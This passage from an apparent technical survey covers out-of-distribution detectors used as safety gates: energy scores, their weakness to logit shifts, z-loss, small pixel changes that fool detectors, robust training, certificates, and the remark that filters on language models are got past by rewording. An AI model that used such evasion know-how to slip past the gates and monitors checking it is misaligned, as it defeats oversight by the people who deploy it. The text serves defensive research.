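| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The average share of unfamiliar pictures let through fell by 18.03 percentage points, which is the paper's headline result. The average AUROC rose by only about one point, and for Textures and SVHN it fell. Energy was therefore much better at this threshold, but not much better at ranking pictures in general. A gate using it would still have let through a third of the unfamiliar pictures.

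The advantage was smaller with CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The average share accepted fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, and the share for SVHN rose slightly.

### Adding the same number to every logit

Liu and colleagues write that energy scores "are provably aligned with the density of inputs". The formula behind this is

log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If the density p(x) has this form, low energy does mean high density. But the formula only defines a density from the energy, provided the constant is finite. It does not show that this density matches the one the training pictures came from.

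They argue that training supplies the match, because it pushes down the energy of familiar pictures. At T = 1, the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are normally trained to minimise, is

−log p_y(x) = −f_y(x) − E(x)

The loss equals the negative energy minus the correct label's logit, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Adding 3 to each logit in the example gives (8, 4, 3). The top probability is still 0.976 and, if the first label is correct, the loss is still 0.025, but the energy falls from −5.02 to −8.02. A gate that flags energies above −6 would flag the input before the change and accept it afterwards, even though the classifier's answer and confidence are the same.

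If the number added to the logits is the same for every input, the developer can move the threshold by the same amount. But the number can also vary with the input. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that any function c(x) can be added to all the logits without changing the class probabilities. The energy then becomes E(x) − c(x). Setting c(x) = E(x) makes every energy zero, so the score can do no better than guessing. Setting c(x) = 2E(x) reverses the ranking, so the most familiar-looking inputs become the most suspicious. All these classifiers have the same class probabilities and training loss.

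Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, make the same point with bell curves. The second author, Yixuan Li, had also co-written the energy paper. Take two classes of a single measurement x, centred at 2 and −2, each with standard deviation 1. One set of logits that gives exactly the right class probabilities is

f₁(x) = 2x − 2 and f₂(x) = −2x − 2

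At x = 2, the centre of the first class, the energy is −2. At x = 6, four standard deviations further out, it is −10, so the energy score rates the distant point as more in-distribution even though its true density is about 3,000 times lower. Subtracting x²/2 from both logits doesn't change the class probabilities, but it makes the energy equal to the negative log density up to a constant. The cross-entropy loss is the same for both versions, but the final layer of a standard classifier computes logits of the first kind, as weighted sums of its features.

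### Why the score works anyway

The energy can be split into a part that the probabilities determine and a part that they don't. At T = 1,

E(x) = (average of log p_i(x) over the classes) − (average logit)

For the logits (5, 1, 0), this is −3.02 − 2 = −5.02. Adding 3 to each logit changes only the second term.

Cross-entropy does not directly constrain the average logit. Its gradient raises the correct logit and lowers the others by the same total amount. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the final layer's class weights therefore sum to zero, and the average of those weights stays at its random initial value. Weight decay, which is often added to shrink weights during training, pulls that average towards zero. The average logit in such a classifier can therefore stay small even though the loss does not require it.

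If the mean logit stays small, the energy mostly reflects the average log-probability across classes. That average can separate two images with nearly the same top probability, because it depends on how small the other probabilities are. This would explain how the score can work well without measuring density.

A temperature test by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Detection got worse when they raised T from 1 to as much as 1,000. At very high temperatures, the energy is approximately a constant minus the average logit, so the test largely isolates the part that cross-entropy leaves free. That part evidently works less well as a score than the full energy at T = 1.

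The energy also depends on the length of the feature vector. If we ignore the final layer's constant terms, doubling that length doubles every logit, so (5, 1, 0) becomes (10, 2, 0). The energy falls from −5.02 to −10.00, while the top probability rises only from 0.976 to 0.9996. An unfamiliar picture that produces a long feature vector pointing towards a known class will therefore have very low energy.

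The best logit score varies between architectures, so a developer can't assume that an advantage measured on one network will carry over to another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares energy, the largest logit and softmax confidence. Softmax confidence did best on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3 and the largest logit on a Swin Transformer.

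### Training the energy to mean something

In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had already noticed the "extra degree of freedom" in the logits and proposed using it. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) is a single network trained both to classify pictures and to model their density. Each training step reduces the usual cross-entropy loss, lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of pictures sampled from the model. To draw a sample, the method starts from noise or an earlier sample and takes 20 small, noisy steps towards lower energy.

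Adding one constant to all of JEM's energies still doesn't change the training objective, because the constant cancels between real and sampled pictures. A shift that varies between pictures no longer cancels, so JEM does train the relative energies. This training relies on the sampler finding the regions where the energy is wrongly low. It was also unstable, and the researchers regularly had to restart it.

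Training the energy as a density did not make it a better detector. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, JEM's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.67, far better than the 0.05 of Glow's likelihood. But the softmax confidence of an ordinary WideResNet reached 0.93, and Liu and colleagues report 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier. This is evidence against the view that energy detects unfamiliar pictures because it approximates their density.

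For text classifiers, *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) considers taking the energy from a separate output instead of the class logits. This lets training adjust the energy with less effect on the classification.

Liu and colleagues took a more direct approach, which they call energy-bounded learning. It adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, using a second collection of pictures as examples of outliers:

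L_energy = average over familiar pictures of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The two margins, m_in and m_out, set the target ranges for the energies. The best values for CIFAR-10 were −23 and −5, so training penalizes familiar pictures with energies above −23 and outliers with energies below −5. A familiar picture with energy −11.19 would contribute about 139 to the average for familiar pictures, and an outlier at −7.11 would contribute about 4.5 to the average for outliers. The total penalty has a weight of 0.1 in the loss.

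Unlike cross-entropy, this loss changes when the same number is added to every logit. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty with one margin, which only required a gap between the two groups' energies. That gap could become stable even though the energies themselves did not. Using two margins made training more stable and set the approximate level of the energies as well as the gap.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection from which the researchers had removed the CIFAR pictures. After this training, the average share of unfamiliar pictures accepted fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. Outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on outliers, lowered it to 8.5% with the same data.

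The method assumes that the training outliers resemble the inputs that will arrive later. With CIFAR-100, it still accepted 64.8% of resized LSUN pictures and 67.2% of iSUN pictures, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 21.2% and 26.1%.

Li and colleagues found another drawback of outlier exposure. A classifier trained with it lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, because it had learned to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of pictures. They tested the version that trains probabilities, so the loss might differ with energy margins. Yang and colleagues also train their unlearning gate towards target energies, using the text to be forgotten in place of outlier pictures.

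### Corrections to the features and logits

Other researchers leave the energy's level alone and correct particular distortions. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that unfamiliar pictures produced unusually large positive values in a few features of the last layer before the logits, which can raise the logits and lower the energy. ReAct caps every feature at a limit c, usually the value that 90% of activations on familiar data fall below, and then computes the energy as before.

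Capping the features assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce more extreme positive feature values than familiar ones. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the cap lowered the average share of unfamiliar pictures accepted from 58.4% to 31.4%. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the uncapped features to classify the pictures it accepts. With the cap set at the 65th percentile instead, the share accepted rose to 74.6%. The gain also varied by dataset. The share accepted fell from 55.7% to 20.4% for nature photographs from iNaturalist, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% for Textures.

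LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, change the classifier before training. Their logits are cosines, which measure the angle between the features and each class's weights and ignore the features' length. The network also learns a temperature between 0 and 1 for each input and divides the cosines by it. The score is

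S(x) = −log Σ_i exp(cos_i(x)/T(x))

The standard energy formula would multiply this by T(x), which would largely undo the division. For example, with a top cosine of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.05, the scaled logit is 18, and multiplying by the temperature returns it to 0.9.

Cosines must lie between −1 and 1, so the network can't add arbitrary numbers to them. The temperature affects the probabilities, and cross-entropy rewards a low temperature when the classifier is right and a high one when it is wrong. Cross-entropy therefore trains the main quantity behind this score. LeVine and colleagues report that the score accepted 12.5% of unfamiliar pictures for CIFAR-10, against 39.7% for the standard energy, and 40.0% against 71.0% for ImageNet.

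The classifier never sees unfamiliar pictures in training, so the method relies on those pictures resembling familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. An unfamiliar picture that looks like an easy example of a known class would get a low temperature and pass.

*TriScore* (2026) addresses a smaller distortion, in which some classes have higher logits than others on all familiar data. It subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, then combines the result with other signals. The subtraction removes fixed differences between classes, but not a shift that varies between inputs.

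Morteza and Li compute the energy without logits. Their score, GEM, fits a bell curve to each class's features and uses distances to the class centres instead. If the features form bell curves of the same shape, GEM follows their density exactly. GEM accepted 57.0% of unfamiliar pictures for CIFAR-100, compared with 73.6% for the standard energy. For CIFAR-10, however, it accepted 37.2%, compared with 33.0% for the standard energy, so following an estimated density did not always help.

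### Uncertainty about labels

Recent work disagrees about what the energy measures if it doesn't measure input density. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) takes the favourable view, treating energy as a measure of uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge. On this account, easy, familiar inputs have low energy, while hard, ambiguous or unfamiliar ones have high energy. That is useful for the paper's purpose, which is deciding how many possible labels to report. A safety gate has to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that are merely ambiguous, which is harder.

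Li and colleagues tested this distinction with ImageNet pictures that contain several objects and so have several correct labels. Logit scores separated these familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Logit scores, including energy, also made the opposite error, accepting more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average across 14 image models. On pictures of striped textures, they did about as well as guessing.

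*CORE* (2026) traces part of the problem to the final layer. Logits depend only on how far the features extend in the directions that separate known classes. If an unfamiliar picture differs from the training data only in other directions, no correction based on the logits alone can detect the difference.

The same weakness appears in text. Li and colleagues took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave it examples from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. Detectors using scores based on the model's uncertainty accepted more than 95% of the SNLI examples and more than 92% of the QNLI examples. SNLI involves the same kind of task as the training data, so accepting it might do little harm, but the task in QNLI is to judge whether a passage answers a question.

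### Next-token logits and z-loss

A language model predicts the next token as a classifier predicts a label, but from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It produces one logit for each token, so the energy formula applies at every position in the text, with the same extra degree of freedom.

An energy gate needs the model's raw logits, so an operator who sees only probabilities can't use one. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the commercial interfaces it used return log-probabilities instead of raw logits. This didn't affect its experiment, because both give the same probabilities. But the energy computed from a full set of log-probabilities is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1.

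In language models, the average logit can drift a long way. Each logit is the dot product of the model's final hidden state and a token's output embedding, which is a learned list of numbers. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that the average logit is therefore the dot product of the hidden state and the average embedding. They cite earlier work finding that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves all the embeddings in a common direction. The resulting shift in the logits depends on the hidden state, so it varies from one position in the text to the next.

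Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding removes the shift without changing the model's probabilities. It does change the energies and may change their order. After centring, the energy equals the average log-probability over the vocabulary, so it adds no information to the probabilities.

Developers control large logits for a different reason, to limit numerical error. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The top probability is 0.142, but rounding 128.5 down to 128 changes it to 0.091. Errors like this can make training unstable.

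A common remedy is z-loss, an extra penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

L_z = λ (log Σ_i exp(f_i))²

At T = 1, the logarithm is minus the energy, so z-loss is λE² and penalises any nonzero energy. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, gives λ as 10⁻⁴. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) still treats z-loss as a standard remedy, alongside centring.

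At an energy of −10, the z-loss penalty is only 0.01 per token, but cross-entropy doesn't oppose it. Kim (2026) shows this in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* by separating out the shift common to all logits. Changing that shift directly affects z-loss but not cross-entropy. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore bring the energy to zero on all its training text without changing any probabilities. Its logits would then equal its log-probabilities, and the energy would carry no information about that text.

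In principle, then, z-loss makes energy less useful to a safety gate. A language model's training text usually includes both harmless and harmful material, and z-loss pushes the energy of both towards the same value. Any remaining difference would have to come from imperfect training, from text unlike anything in the training data, or from later training that deliberately separates the energies.

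The target is also a choice. Kim mostly uses a version that pushes the logarithm towards log V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, the target energy is then about −10.8 instead of 0, so a threshold suited to one version would be meaningless for the other.

On unfamiliar text, a model trained with z-loss could have an energy above or below the target. A gate might then work better if it flagged energies far from the target in either direction, as the typicality test does with likelihoods. Kim and Stollenwerk and colleagues measured how z-loss affects training, not detection, so their results don't show how much of the signal remains in practice.

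## Small deliberate changes that move an image detector's score

The house numbers and textures that got past the detectors described so far were ordinary pictures that nobody had designed to pass. Someone who wants a gate to accept or reject a particular input may also alter it first. With image detectors, changes too slight for a viewer to notice are often enough to change the result.

### Lowering or raising the score

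The attacker starts with a picture x and adds a change δ. No pixel value may move by more than a limit ε:

|δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that minimizes the OOD score S(x + δ) to get an unfamiliar picture accepted, or maximizes it to get a familiar one rejected. A common choice of ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, report that changes of this size do not alter what a picture shows.

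Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, limit pixel changes because an attacker often wants to preserve what the picture shows, and pictures with nearly equal pixel values look alike. They mostly assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and any defence, so that a defence can't appear strong only because it is secret.

Both attacks are possible because the score is a differentiable function of the pixels. The same kind of calculation that trains a network can give the slope of the score with respect to each pixel value. For a small change,

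S(x + δ) − S(x) ≈ Σ_i δ_i · ∂S/∂x_i

and the largest shift within the limit is about ε Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|. Each pixel contributes very little, but a CIFAR-sized picture has 3,072 values and the attacker can make them all push the same way.

In the energy paper's example, the house number's energy was 4.08 above the familiar photograph's. With ε = 8/255 and pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1, an average slope of 0.042 would be enough to close that gap. If all the slopes were that size, random noise of the same strength would typically move the energy by about 0.07, because most of its effects would cancel out. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a chosen change.

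### Why fooling the classifier is a different attack

Someone attacking a detector tries to move its score and, unlike someone attacking a classifier, doesn't need to change the label. An unfamiliar picture has no correct label, so the attacker can imitate whichever known class is easiest.

Researchers can therefore overestimate a detector's robustness if they test it with an attack on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested OSAD, a defence whose developers had attacked only the classifier. When they altered CIFAR-10 pictures to change the classifier's label, accuracy fell to 41.9%, but the detector's AUROC was still 0.813. When they altered the pictures to move the OOD score instead, accuracy was 77.7% and the AUROC fell to 0.544.

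Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar picture that someone has altered to fool the classifier. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tests whether 16 detectors can catch such pictures, and concludes that current methods are not ready for real-world use while they remain vulnerable to them. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) faults earlier detectors for classing such pictures as OOD, which the 2024 paper would count as a success.

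### The attacks of 2019 and 2022

Sehwag and colleagues attacked ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier, two detectors built on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The calibrated classifier is trained partly on synthetic pictures near the edge of the familiar data, for which it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes. Both detectors rely on the classifier being less confident about unfamiliar pictures, and their thresholds accepted 95% of familiar ones. The researchers altered unfamiliar pictures so that the classifier would confidently assign them to a randomly chosen class.

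ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered pictures in every unfamiliar collection. With changes of up to 8/255, it missed 68.8% of ImageNet pictures and 81.6% of photographs from the internet. With changes of up to 16/255, it missed 97.4% of ImageNet pictures, 98.7% of internet photographs and 99.8% of handwritten digits.

The confidence-calibrated detector did better, but it still passed up to 47.5% of altered unfamiliar pictures. That figure is for ImageNet pictures with changes limited to 16/255, compared with 16.5% for the same collection before the changes. Doubling the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 barely helped the attacker, and removing it did not bring the miss rate close to 100%.

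This may reflect a weakness in the attack rather than a strength of the detector. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the slopes carried too little information to guide the attack. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, later explained that a network's output can be completely flat around an unfamiliar picture, so that every slope is zero, even though a successful change exists further away. In their tests they had to add attacks that reused changes found on other networks, because otherwise some detectors would have looked much more robust than they were.

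Raising a score can also do damage. Sehwag and colleagues took 30 harmless pictures, including handwritten digits, that Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service had rated as safe, and altered them so that the service assigned them to categories such as "explicit" and "gore". They had access only to the model's confidence scores, not its weights. That model is a classifier, not an OOD detector, but an attacker could do the same to a gate that sends flagged pictures to human reviewers, and a flood of them would take up the reviewers' time.

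Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a wider range of detectors, including several that their developers had called robust. They changed familiar pictures, unfamiliar pictures or both by up to 8/255. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets.

| Detector | No changes | Familiar pictures changed | Unfamiliar pictures changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
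| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OSAD, softmax confidence | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The vision transformer, a modern image classifier with no special defence, lost its near-perfect detection. When the researchers changed both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, almost every unfamiliar picture scored as more familiar than the familiar ones. ALOE trains on altered versions of both kinds of picture, but its developers had tested it with changes of only 1/255. ATD is the researchers' own defence.

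The last column overstates the problem for many gates, because someone trying to get one picture through controls only that picture, not the familiar pictures other users send. The column for changed unfamiliar pictures is a better guide to evasion. In that column, Mahalanobis distance on the vision transformer still fell from almost perfect detection to no better than guessing.

### Training on altered outliers

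The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training pictures to make the network err as much as possible, then trains it to handle them correctly. Altering only familiar pictures does not protect against unfamiliar ones. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way and made it assign 22.9% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures to a wrong class they had chosen. When they started from random noise instead, they succeeded 87.9% of the time.

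*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains on altered outliers instead. Its classifier has an extra class for unfamiliar pictures, and the probability of that class is the OOD score. Before each pass through the training data, the method scores a large random sample of outliers and keeps those with relatively low scores, which are harder to recognise as outliers. It skips the very hardest when the outlier collection may contain pictures like the familiar ones. It then alters half of the outliers in each training batch to make them look as familiar as possible.

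On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, ordinary outlier exposure let through 3.66% of unfamiliar pictures and 99.94% of altered ones. ATOM let through 1.69% and 20.55%. The share of altered pictures let through rose to 99.90% when ATOM's training left out the alterations, and to 44.31% when it used randomly chosen outliers.

The protection was narrower than these figures suggest, since a network that has learned to resist one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another. Chen and colleagues also tried 75 versions of each unfamiliar picture with ordinary corruptions, such as blur or noise, and kept the version that looked most familiar to the detector. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATOM accepted 38.72% of unfamiliar pictures with small pixel changes but 93.15% of the corrupted ones.

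ATOM also did much worse when other researchers attacked it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested it on different collections of unfamiliar pictures, with changes of up to 8/255. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.983 to 0.447 when they altered the unfamiliar pictures, and to 0.156 when they altered familiar ones, which ATOM's training does not protect.

ATD, the defence in the last row of the table, adds a second source of outliers, a network that generates features imitating those of familiar pictures. Another network learns to tell the generated features from the real ones, and also trains on altered familiar pictures and altered real outliers. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) reports a test of ATD on CIFAR-100 pictures alone, which resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than most of the eight collections in the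 earlier average. The test also used a longer attack on both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures. ATD's AUROC was 0.820 without the attack and 0.371 with it.

### Robust detection from 2024 to 2026

Mirzaei and Mathis report the best results under attack among these methods. Their detector, AROS, needs no outlier pictures. It takes features from an adversarially trained classifier, fits a bell curve to each class and draws artificial outliers from the curves' low-density edges. Another layer treats each set of features as the starting position of a moving point. Training encourages the points for familiar and unfamiliar inputs to settle in different places, so that the effect of a small change to the starting position fades away.

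With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, AROS had an AUROC of 0.882 on unaltered pictures and 0.801 when the researchers altered both groups by up to 8/255. Their strongest attack lowered it to 0.764. AROS still makes many errors at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, where Mirzaei and Mathis report an error rate of 39.3% without changes and 45.2% with them. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, its AUROC under attack was between 0.68 and 0.75 for five unfamiliar collections.

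AROS replaces part of the model and needs special training. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) look for a defence that works with an existing classifier. They also show that the ordinary energy score is still vulnerable to small changes. On CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 reduced its AUROC to 0.208 when made to familiar pictures and to 0.032 when made to unfamiliar ones. Changes of 4/255 to unfamiliar pictures reduced it to 0.229.

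The ROSS method makes 25 noisy copies of a picture, scores each one and takes the median. It also measures how widely the scores vary, because they tend to vary more for unfamiliar pictures. If the median already suggests a familiar picture, consistent scores make ROSS rate it as even more familiar. ROSS can process the copies in parallel, so the time per picture rose only from 9.6 to about 11.4 milliseconds in a test on one graphics card.

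At 8/255, ROSS raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.208 to 0.570 when the attack altered familiar pictures, and from 0.032 to 0.512 when it altered unfamiliar ones. This takes the detector from being systematically wrong to little better than guessing. A gate set to accept 95% of familiar pictures would still accept 93.7% of altered unfamiliar ones. At 2/255, the AUROCs with ROSS were 0.780 and 0.806, so ROSS is more useful against weaker changes.

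The amount of noise sets a trade-off between ordinary detection and robustness. Using GEN, a score based on the classifier's probabilities, Stoica and colleagues got these AUROCs for CIFAR-10:

| Noise level | No changes | Familiar pictures changed by 8/255 | Unfamiliar pictures changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
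| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

At the highest noise level the attack makes little difference, mainly because the detector has little ability left to lose.

Some papers summarise robustness in ways that suit a benchmark better than a safety gate. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* averages its results over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. An attacker will choose whichever attack works best, so the worst result matters more for a gate than the average. Even the worst result is only an upper limit on the detector's true robustness, since a better attack may exist.

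### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists within a stated limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtain one by following ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. Repeating this for every unit and layer gives limits on the differences between the final logits. If u_kl is the upper limit on f_k − f_l, then for every permitted change

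confidence ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)

The ranges usually widen from layer to layer, so in an ordinary network the limit is too loose to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the limit low around a large set of outliers. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the certificate guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.6/255, can raise their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence in any class to 22.7%. A completely uncertain classifier would have 10% confidence in each class.

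The guarantee covers changes to that picture within that limit. It does not cover larger changes, rotations, or another chimpanzee picture for which the calculation gives a weaker limit. It also does not stop an attacker from making a familiar picture look unfamiliar. It applies to softmax confidence but not to energy, because it limits only the differences between logits, and those differences do not determine the energy.

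The next table shows this trade-off for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated by assigning every unfamiliar picture the highest confidence the proof allows and leaving the familiar pictures unchanged. ACET is an adversarial training method with no such proof.

| Training | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no changes | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
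|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| Certified, easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Certified, all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Certification barely reduced classification accuracy. A comparable method that certifies the labels of familiar pictures reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid most of that loss because they require stability around unfamiliar pictures, which have no correct label for the classifier to preserve.

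Detection gets worse instead. When the proof covered all outliers, the AUROC on unaltered pictures was 0.700, against 0.924 for outlier exposure. The outlier collection contained some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, so forcing confidence down around every outlier also lowered it on familiar pictures. Applying the worst-case penalty to only the easiest 80% of outliers recovered much of the loss but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 0.423, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

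Much stronger guarantees are possible when the familiar and unfamiliar pictures have less in common. For a classifier trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 at a limit of 0.03. Its classification accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

Large networks pose a further problem. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), most formal verification methods work only on models much smaller than those in use. Randomized smoothing scales better. It adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the model gives each answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the resulting certified distance as

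r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁))

where σ is the noise level, p₀ is a cautious low estimate of how often the commonest answer appears, p₁ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve.

For example, if σ = 0.25, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, the certified distance is about 0.32. This is usually a straight-line distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a small picture by 8/255 moves it about 1.74, more than five times as far. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* puts the usual number of noisy copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands per input. ROSS needs only 25 because it provides no proof.

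### Why text has no equivalent of eight steps per pixel

A language model also computes its scores with a differentiable network, but its input is a sequence of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the score has a slope with respect to each of those numbers. However, a small step along these slopes usually leads to numbers that no token produces, so the slopes guide an attacker less directly than they do with images.

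The discreteness of text can even help a developer if an attacker may change only a few tokens. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million variants that differ in one token, and the developer could in principle score them all. With three changed tokens there are about 10¹⁷ variants, which is too many to score individually, so the developer would need a proof that covers many of them at once.

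Counting changed tokens is also a poor way to measure whether a text has kept its meaning. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word but mean opposite things. "Penicillin gives her an allergic reaction" shares few words with the first sentence but could report the same fact. A limit on pixel changes roughly guarantees that an image's content stays the same, but there is no agreed measure that does this for text.

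If a small change is defined by distance in an embedding space, errors in the model that computes the embedding become errors in the definition. A certificate for every point within some distance would include many points that correspond to no text, and could leave out a rewording that the model places far away.

An attacker who writes text has no reason to stay close to an original version. The request only has to get the wanted answer, so the attacker can rephrase all of it, change the language or spread it over several messages. People get forbidden requests past language-model filters by rewording or disguising them. The attacker therefore has a much wider range of useful changes than someone limited to small changes to a picture, even though each change to text is coarser.

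This makes both kinds of defence harder to transfer. Adversarial training needs altered examples, and ATOM's results with corrupted pictures suggest that training on some kinds of rewording may leave others uncovered. A certificate needs a precise set of permitted changes. A developer can define one, such as all replacements of up to two tokens, but the guarantee would not cover the same question asked in a different sentence.

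## Inputs that closely resemble the training data

An unfamiliar input can get past a detector without being altered if it looks enough like the reference data. Researchers call such inputs near-distribution, or near-OOD, and contrast them with far-OOD inputs, which differ from the reference data in most respects. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, the house numbers in SVHN are far-OOD. Detectors that use generative models' likelihoods have failed on SVHN, but it is usually an easier test for a classifier than near-OOD data such as CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains other animals, vehicles and everyday objects, and both CIFAR datasets are subsets of the same larger collection of web images.

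*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for a nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the most similar training pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.927 for SVHN, which contains house numbers, and 0.897 for CIFAR-100. The gap is wider in false alarms once a gate picks a threshold. A threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers would flag 22.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, while one that catches 95% of the CIFAR-100 pictures would flag 37.6%.

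### Large-scale pretraining in 2021

In 2021, several detectors had AUROCs close to 0.99 for telling CIFAR-100 from SVHN, but the best AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 was about 0.85. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan raised the CIFAR-10 result to 0.96 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

One study took a vision transformer pretrained to classify ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. It then scored each test image by the Mahalanobis distance from its features, taken just before the final layer, to the nearest class. Softmax confidence from the same network reached 0.92. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.985.

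The type of network and the pretraining both mattered. A ResNet-50 pretrained on the same images reached only 0.817 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and a larger ResNet reached 0.901. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 0.888.

Even at an AUROC of 0.96, a gate set to catch 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures would also flag 18.7% of CIFAR-100 pictures. Some of the remaining errors are arguably not errors. The CIFAR-10 pictures that the network scored as most similar to its training data included a fox labelled as a cat, a kangaroo labelled as a deer, and vans and trucks that closely resembled CIFAR-100's buses and pickup trucks. One of the researchers tried an easier version of the task by hand, picking out CIFAR-10 pictures from a mixture of both collections, and also scored about 0.96.

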